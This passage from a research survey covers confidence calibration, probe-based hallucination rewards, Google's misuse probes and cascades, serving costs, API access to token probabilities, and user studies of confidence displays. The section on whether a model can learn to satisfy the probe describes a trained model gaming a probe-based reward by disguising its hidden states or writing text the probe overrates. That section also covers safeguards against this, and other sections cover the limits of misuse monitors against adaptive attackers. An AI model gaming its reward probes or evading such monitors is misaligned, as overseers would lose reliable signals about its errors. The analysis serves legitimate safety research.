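The results with the ordinary reward support the argument about incentives. On HotpotQA, the model trained with this reward got 63% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. On the new tasks, its accuracy was almost the same as the base model's (53.9% against 53.3%), but its calibration was worse, so the reward had made it more overconfident.

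RLCR was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%) and slightly more accurate on the new tasks (56.2% against 53.9%). Its advantage over simpler scores depends on the task. On HotpotQA, the answer's token probabilities ranked answers better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Those probabilities were poorly calibrated, but an operator with marked answers could have corrected that. On the new tasks, RLCR was clearly the best at ranking and had the lowest calibration error, but that error was still 21 points, too large for an operator to take the stated percentages literally.

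The comparison is not a strong test of probes because the linear probe read the model's last layer, which is often not the best one. The separate classifier, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, needed far more computation than a probe and still transferred less well than RLCR.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave weaker results. RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The researchers closed this gap by first training the model on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis from DeepSeek-R1. However, that version was less accurate on new tasks than plain RLCR (43.8% against 50.9%), perhaps because the extra training made the model forget other skills.

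In RLCR, the model also writes out its reasons for doubt, and this analysis alone could explain the improvement. In a test on HotpotQA, however, asking the ordinarily trained model for such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and an operator could skip the analysis to cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113.

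The model's confidence was still somewhat inconsistent after training. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on new tasks, though not as high as the ordinarily trained model's.

### Using probes as the reward

Damani and colleagues could compute their reward automatically because each question had a reference answer. A page of biography has no such key, and checking every claim with a web search is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal states of models. They trained Gemma 3 12B on prompts from LongFact++, Obeso and colleagues' set of questions. The method has four steps:

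1. One probe finds the factual claims in the model's answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. Both learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check the claims.
2. When the second probe's score passes a threshold, the software asks the model to reconsider the claim in a separate context. The model chooses to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage to match.
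3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Both learned from Gemini's judgments. The software multiplies the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma model provides.
4. Reinforcement learning makes passages with high rewards more likely. To stop the model from always choosing the easier option, the researchers steered it toward 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

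The probes also work at run time. The software inserts the new passage after the doubtful claim, and the model continues from there. In one example the researchers selected, the model wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, then added that he had won it seven times. In the strongest version, the model writes 32 candidate passages. A majority vote decides whether to retract or correct the claim, and the software keeps the passage that the reward probe scores highest.

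That version reduced hallucinations by 58%, but much of the reduction does not come from training alone.

| Setup | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model without probes at run time | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and inserted passages | about 31% |
| Trained model, with passages kept outside the answer | about 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and inserted passages, best of 32 | 58% |

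An operator who deployed only the trained model would get the 10% reduction, which is a side effect of training because the rewards applied to the model's corrections and not to its first drafts. Adding the probes to the original model would give a reduction of about 31% without any reinforcement learning. Combining training and probes gives a larger reduction than the sum of the two, since the trained model writes better corrections when the probes prompt it.

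Prasad and colleagues also divide the 58% by mechanism. Changes in the model's behavior account for 10 points, and the retractions and corrections for 13. The other 35 come from the effect of inserted passages on the text that follows. A corrected error no longer leads to mistakes later in the answer, and a retraction in the text may make the model more careful with other claims. Most of this effect needs no training, since Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, puts it at 24.9% for the original model. Some of the effect may come from making fewer claims, as answers with inserted passages contained 59.1 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model.

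At run time, the system still left about two-thirds of the trained model's false claims unresolved. The probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%. About 15% of the claims the probes flagged were true.

### Cost and side effects

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Goodfire reports a cost of about $2,500 for the whole 360-step run, which is inconsistent with the paper's figure, but both amounts are far below the Gemini estimate. The 90-fold ratio covers only the scoring of passages during training. The operator must also pay for the labels used to train the probes.

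With the probes off, the trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not reduced its errors by writing less. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Results on ten standard benchmarks were mostly unchanged, and Goodfire reports no degradation, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. A drop of that size is unlikely to be chance on a test with thousands of questions. Repeated or severe insertions sometimes made the rest of an answer break down.

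The study offers some evidence that hidden states are useful as a training signal. The researchers compared the reward probes with asking the original Gemma to rate its own passages from 1 to 10. When each method chose among 256 candidates, the probes' choices resolved nearly 15 percentage points more errors. As in earlier comparisons, though, some of the difference may be due to the probes having been trained on labelled data.

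### Can a model learn to satisfy the probe?

When the reward is a probe's estimate of whether a correction is good, reinforcement learning reinforces any change that raises the estimate. The model might alter its hidden states so that the probe gives a bad correction a high score, or it might find wording that the probe overrates. Neither would make the text more accurate, and altering the hidden states would also make the probe useless as a monitor.

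As their main safeguard, Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text that the trained model writes. Changes in the trained model's hidden states can then affect the reward only by changing the text, which removes the incentive to disguise those states. The trained model could still write misleading text, and the ratings for legibility and relevance only partly guard against this. The probes also make mistakes that training could exploit. In one of the paper's examples, a failed correction received a score of 0.785.

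The evidence suggests that the safeguard worked during this run. According to Gemini's grades, the model successfully corrected or retracted a larger share of its errors as training progressed, so the higher rewards reflected real improvement. The researchers also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own hidden states and used them to choose among 32 passages. The success rates were almost the same as when the probes used the frozen copy's hidden states, which indicates that training had not disrupted the information the probes rely on. They tested this on only one trained model.

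Goodfire also cites the gains from choosing among more passages as evidence that the probes stayed useful after training, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. In the paper's main test of up to 256 candidates, all the passages came from the original model, so the gains show that the probes remain useful under heavy selection but not that they still work after training. For the trained model, choosing the best of 32 passages improved the overall result only slightly.

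A more serious limitation is that Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades, using much the same prompts and tools. If the model had learned to write corrections that Gemini wrongly accepts, the evaluation would have counted them as successes. The researchers checked many labels by hand, which reduces but does not remove this risk. They also say longer training might defeat the safeguard, and 360 steps on one 12-billion-parameter model cannot rule that out. A Stanford student report from June 2026 describes a collapse in a small model, but this is weak evidence about larger models or this safeguard. A better test would train for much longer and have people, or a grader unrelated to the labels, check the results.

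The probes used to detect false claims were less likely to become unreliable than the reward probes, because training never rewarded the model for changing their scores. An operator can keep some of that protection by training with one set of probes and monitoring with another. But if both sets were trained on the same labels, both may score the same text wrongly.

### Putting a probe's reading into words

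Damani and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Mielke and colleagues trained a language model to adjust its responses to match an external probe's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. This lets a reader see the estimate in the text, without access to hidden states or a separate score.

A model that faithfully reports a probe's reading will repeat the probe's mistakes. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.53 on new tasks, so a model trained to report it would have conveyed almost nothing about which answers were right. Rewarding stated confidence against the actual outcomes gave an AUROC of 0.68 on the same tasks. Where reference answers exist, a developer can therefore train the model on the outcomes. Reporting a probe makes more sense for long factual text, where checking every claim takes a lot of work and a probe trained on a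 limited number of labels can score many more answers.

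## Evidence from deployed systems and their users

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from research code run on saved questions. Companies have published much less about uncertainty scores in working products. The best-documented commercial use of hidden states is at Google, which uses probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The developers had to solve practical problems that would also arise with a probe for factual errors, although their probes do not estimate whether an answer is true.

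### Google's probes for misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the prompt. Separating harmful cybersecurity requests from legitimate ones is difficult because attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary. A student who asks how a well-known breach happened, or a programmer who wants a security review, should get an answer.

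The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. However, their main results are error rates on test sets, not counts of attacks stopped or customers wrongly blocked in actual use.

Because attacks are rare, false alarms are the main constraint. The probe the researchers selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If 100 of a million prompts were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flag in 78 would be right. Factual errors are much more common. If 100,000 of a million answers were wrong, the same rates would give about 91,000 correct warnings and 6,300 false ones. None of the factual probes described so far comes close to those rates on realistic long answers.

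Expert labels for misuse are also easier to get, because a security specialist can usually tell from a prompt whether it asks for an attack.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* also describes classifiers that check the model's output for cyber and biology misuse as the model generates it. They sometimes pause the output for several seconds and occasionally interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that separate systems watch GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour. The guides do not say whether any of these monitors read hidden states, and they describe none that looks for factual errors.

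### What happens on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The simplest probe, which averages its scores across all tokens, failed almost completely because a short relevant passage hardly changes the average of a long prompt. If 30 relevant tokens score 10 each and all others score −1, the average is 4.5 in a 60-token prompt, which is above a threshold of 0, but −0.9996 in a 900,000-token prompt.

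Using the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of triggering a false alarm.

The selected probe calculates a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one. A short passage can still trigger it, but a single odd token is less likely to. The table gives results on long inputs.

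| Classifier | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe trained and tested with highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

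Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the saved hidden states no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The probe's design mattered more than random variation between training runs. Choosing the best of 100 runs typically lowered the overall error by 0.3 percentage points, while the best design had an error 3.9 points below that of the averaged linear probe.

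The same trade-off applies to factual probes. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged over the whole response, so a single unsupported phrase affects the result less as responses get longer. If an operator combined Obeso and colleagues' entity scores into one warning per page, longer pages would trigger more false warnings. Either kind of probe needs testing on the longest answers the operator expects.

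### Probes against prompted language models

Kramár and colleagues combine all the error rates into one weighted average, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. The selected probe's error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They write that one probe outperformed all the language models, but no probe in their results table has an error below 2.38%.

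The published averages also match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, although the paper gives that weight as 5. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2% and Flash's about 3.1%. Flash has the lower error with either weight. The argument for using the probe is its cost, which the researchers put at less than one ten-thousandth of a language model's.

Neither kind of classifier is close to reliable. In conversations that became malicious over several turns, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks and Flash missed 14%. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

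### Sending only the doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade of monitors uses the probe for easy cases and a language model for the rest. It has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
- If the score is between them, a language model decides.

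The larger model here judges the input instead of answering it, as it did in the cascades described earlier, but the savings arise in the same way. Sending the larger model 8% of prompts, if they are of typical length, costs about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them. One cascade with Flash as the second stage had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that only about 2% of prompts reached Flash.

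The combination can outperform the language model alone because the two classifiers make different mistakes. Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of short harmless prompts, or 30 in 10,000. If the probe clears 25 of those before they reach Flash, Flash can wrongly flag only the other five. Sending Flash more cases than necessary would bring back some of its errors, and the researchers' curves show total error rising past a certain point.

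The size of the improvement is uncertain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers plotted each curve from test results at different thresholds, so its best point partly reflects chance. Still, earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, cited in the paper, also found that a cascade kept most of a language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone.

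An operator could build the same system for factual errors, with a web search as the second stage, but it would probably save less. A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well gives few scores extreme enough to act on, so more answers would need the web search.

### Running costs

Hussain and Kantarcioglu timed their hallucination detectors on Llama 3.3 70B. SelfCheckGPT, the sampling method in their comparison, draws ten more answers and uses an entailment classifier to look for contradictions.

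| Method | Added time per prompt | Memory | Extra model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on token log probabilities | 2.1 ms | 11 MB | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 111 ms | 635 MB | 0 |
| DRIFT | 1,191 ms | 4,243 MB | 0 |
| P(True) | not given | not given | 1 |
| SelfCheckGPT | about 10 minutes of processor time | not given | 10 |

The times for the two probes, SAPLMA and DRIFT, exclude the time needed to obtain the hidden states. The paper gives a shared time of 9.6 milliseconds per prompt for this, but that is just the 15.6 seconds of loading time divided by the 1,634 test prompts, and it excludes running the 70-billion-parameter model. A system that probes its own model as it answers already has the hidden states, but an observer model has to process the whole text, which takes much longer than running the probe.

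The figure of ten minutes per prompt for SelfCheckGPT is hard to believe. At that rate, the 1,634 prompts would take 272 processor-hours. The researchers report that the full evaluation of a 70-billion-parameter model took 18 to 24 hours, but their server has eight graphics processors and could supply at most 192 processor-hours in a day. Ten extra generations is the safer figure for planning. A server can run them at the same time, which shortens the wait but still requires most of the computation.

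A probe could probably also run faster than SAPLMA's 0.1 seconds. For this model, a linear probe on one hidden state needs only 8,192 multiplications. In tests of another system, a small neural network that performs about 197,000 multiplications ran in 0.16 milliseconds on a laptop. The surrounding software must therefore account for most of SAPLMA's time.

### Probes inside a running service

The other system, Undercurrent, is open-source software for running probes while a model answers. This is harder than probing saved states because serving software such as vLLM processes tokens from many users in a single pass, and the mix changes at every step (Khatri, 2026, *Undercurrent*). One pass might contain three tokens from one user's prompt and the 41st token of another user's conversation. Undercurrent reads the scheduler's records at each step to work out which request and position each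 hidden state belongs to.

A probe can run inline or in the background. An inline probe makes the model wait and can stop the answer. A background probe only records its scores, so it causes no delay, but it may miss tokens if it falls behind. In vLLM, stopping takes effect only at the next scheduling step, so at least one more token usually appears. An inline probe with a time limit can also hold up every request in the same batch.

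Khatri tested eight inline neural-network probes on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using a laptop without a graphics processor. The probes added 1.28 milliseconds to each token, which took about 47 milliseconds to generate. The effect on overall speed was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. The same 1.28 milliseconds could be significant on faster hardware, since it would add 13% if a server generated a token every 10 milliseconds. Khatri makes no claim about overhead on graphics processors.

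Another test used a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per token, close to the time Hussain and Kantarcioglu report for SAPLMA. When Undercurrent let the probe skip tokens, generation was no slower, but the probe processed only about half of them. When generation had to wait for the probe, speed fell by 53%, so a delay that is acceptable once per answer is too long to repeat for every token.

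Undercurrent's vLLM version is experimental. Khatri has validated it with only one model worker, although operators often split large models across several. To use it, operators have to turn off one of vLLM's speed optimizations. It also comes without trained probes, so they have to collect labels and test for the problems described earlier. In Khatri's demonstration, a probe for toxic comments stopped an answer after one token, but this shows only that the software works.

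### What outside customers can obtain

Customers of the large commercial providers cannot read hidden states, and many can no longer get token probabilities either. The table covers models from three providers.

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently available with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not returned, according to a user |
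| Claude | Ignored when requested through the OpenAI-compatible interface, as of 2025 |

OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless reasoning is off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so developers using them cannot get token probabilities. Amit and colleagues found that the probabilities of a final answer become less informative after reasoning, so the loss may be smaller than it seems. Developers must also remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on. They can still ask the same question ten times, but they can't use temperature to control how much the answers vary.

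Even where an interface offers probabilities, the feature can be unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All the models returned the probability of the chosen token, but several gave server errors when users asked for two or more alternatives, which are needed to calculate token entropy. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who used token probabilities as confidence scores for classification labels got an empty list of probabilities whenever they required the model to answer in a fixed data format.

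Google introduced token probabilities on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. Later models do not return them. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes an error message saying that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature. It had worked for the user who posted the message until that day. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash also lack token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. According to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google's newer programming interface also lacks the relevant settings.

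These forum posts are reports from individual users and do not cover Google's newest models. The evidence on Claude is even older. In 2025, Anthropic's guide for developers switching from OpenAI's software listed token probabilities among the settings its interface ignored. The interface also returned only one answer per request, so sampling ten answers took ten requests. Operators should check any model with a test request before designing a system around its probabilities, and again after each update.

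Customers of these models often have to choose between asking the model how confident it is, comparing its repeated answers, and using a second model. The second model can be an open model that reads the first model's answer, with a probe on its internal states, or a commercial model that still returns probabilities and judges whether the answer is true.

### Human review and outcomes in practice

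Papers often justify uncertainty scores by saying that a person can review the doubtful cases. No operator in medicine, customer service or content moderation appears to have published results from using a language model's uncertainty score to decide what people review.

Recent coverage of medical AI describes research and proposals. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes an MIT framework that would compare a clinical model's certainty with the supporting evidence and suggest a further test or a specialist consultation when certainty exceeds the evidence. *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* (Miller) presents a framework from Washington University that helps clinical language models judge when to be cautious. *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?* (DeBonis) concludes that language models do not admit uncertainty by default, but that interventions can help them do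 so.

A useful field study would compare selecting answers by score with randomly selecting the same number for review. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and staff can check 200. Random selection would give them about 20 wrong answers. If selecting by score gave them 50 and they recognized 40 as wrong, the clinic could compare that 40 with the number staff caught in random review. It would also need to sample the 800 unchecked answers to estimate how many errors remained. AUROC measures only how well the score selects cases, not whether reviewers recognize the errors.

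Developers' guides to current models contain few figures on this subject. In its guide, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question when the reply could change the result, but gives no rates for clarifying questions, refusals or false answers. The open models that Goloburda and colleagues tested rarely asked such questions. OpenAI's guide also includes prompts for operators who want fewer interruptions, one of which tells the model to leave out unsolicited warnings and disclaimers about hypothetical risks. An operator who uses this prompt should check that the model still expresses uncertainty when appropriate. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are more informative, but they concern older models.

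### What people think a confidence score means

An accurate score helps users only if they understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should I Trust This?* through interviews, a survey and an experiment, all in the United States between March and June 2025.

In one interview study, all eight participants, aged 16 to 29, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A user who thinks "85%" means the system has checked the answer has less reason to verify it than one who expects 15 in 100 such answers to be wrong.

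The survey covered 1,000 adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence in health advice, and 59% thought so for everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. Respondents more often searched online or looked at the sources. Only 14 said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did.

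### First impressions and decisions

In the experiment, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or medicine. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. Some participants saw no indicator, while the rest saw a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or hedged wording. The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

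Participants were poor at recognizing errors. Those who saw some form of confidence rated the accuracy of right answers 3.77 out of 5 on average and wrong answers 3.62. The confidence level had almost exactly the same effect, with answers averaging 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The two effects showed no sign of interacting, so they roughly add up. The gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers doubles to about 0.3 points if right answers get high scores and wrong ones get low scores, and disappears if the scores are reversed. Displaying a confidence score can therefore help or mislead users, depending on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

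The type of indicator mattered even less. Initial trust was slightly higher with confidence labels or source icons than with percentages, but no indicator differed significantly from showing none. In the interviews, most people had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, so asking users which display they like is a poor way to choose one.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Once participants knew, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. The first impression can still do harm outside an experiment, where nobody tells users the right answer a minute later and a gardener may not learn that the advice was wrong until the plant has died.

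Trust fell further on average after high-confidence displays (by 0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (by 0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people may judge confident errors especially harshly, and that chatbots should therefore err on the side of low confidence. The larger drop supports this less than it seems to, because people who saw high confidence tended to start with more trust and did not necessarily end with less. The experiment also measured ratings, not whether people followed or checked the advice.

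### Hedged wording and repeated use

Developers can also have a model express doubt in the wording of its answer. Warren and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which a chatbot began answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". The hedging changed how much people trusted and relied on the answer, but the effect depended heavily on the exact phrase. People also differ widely in how they interpret expressions such as "very confident". Developers who train a model to hedge therefore need to test how users respond to the wording, as well as whether the doubt it expresses is accurate.

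Marking the doubtful parts of an answer gives readers more guidance than a single score for the whole answer, and one of the interviewees suggested it. The evidence is mixed. In one study that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting based on factuality made answers easier to check. In another, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. How many more they reject probably depends on the detector's false alarms, which were common in the tests of entity probes on long text.

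Some effects of showing people a model's confidence may appear only with repeated exposure. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared groups over ten rounds of questions in an experiment that 1,364 people completed. People who saw both the model's answers and its confidence gradually began to give their own first answers faster than the other groups. Seeing the model's answers also made people more confident, particularly when they saw its confidence too. Since stated confidence is usually too high, displaying it without correction may pass some of that overconfidence on to users.

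A study's design can also make an accurate confidence score seem less useful than it is. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), participants received feedback after every question. According to the paper, they could learn from this feedback how reliable the model was, even without confidence scores. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, so an accurate score might help them more than it helped the participants, if they can interpret it.
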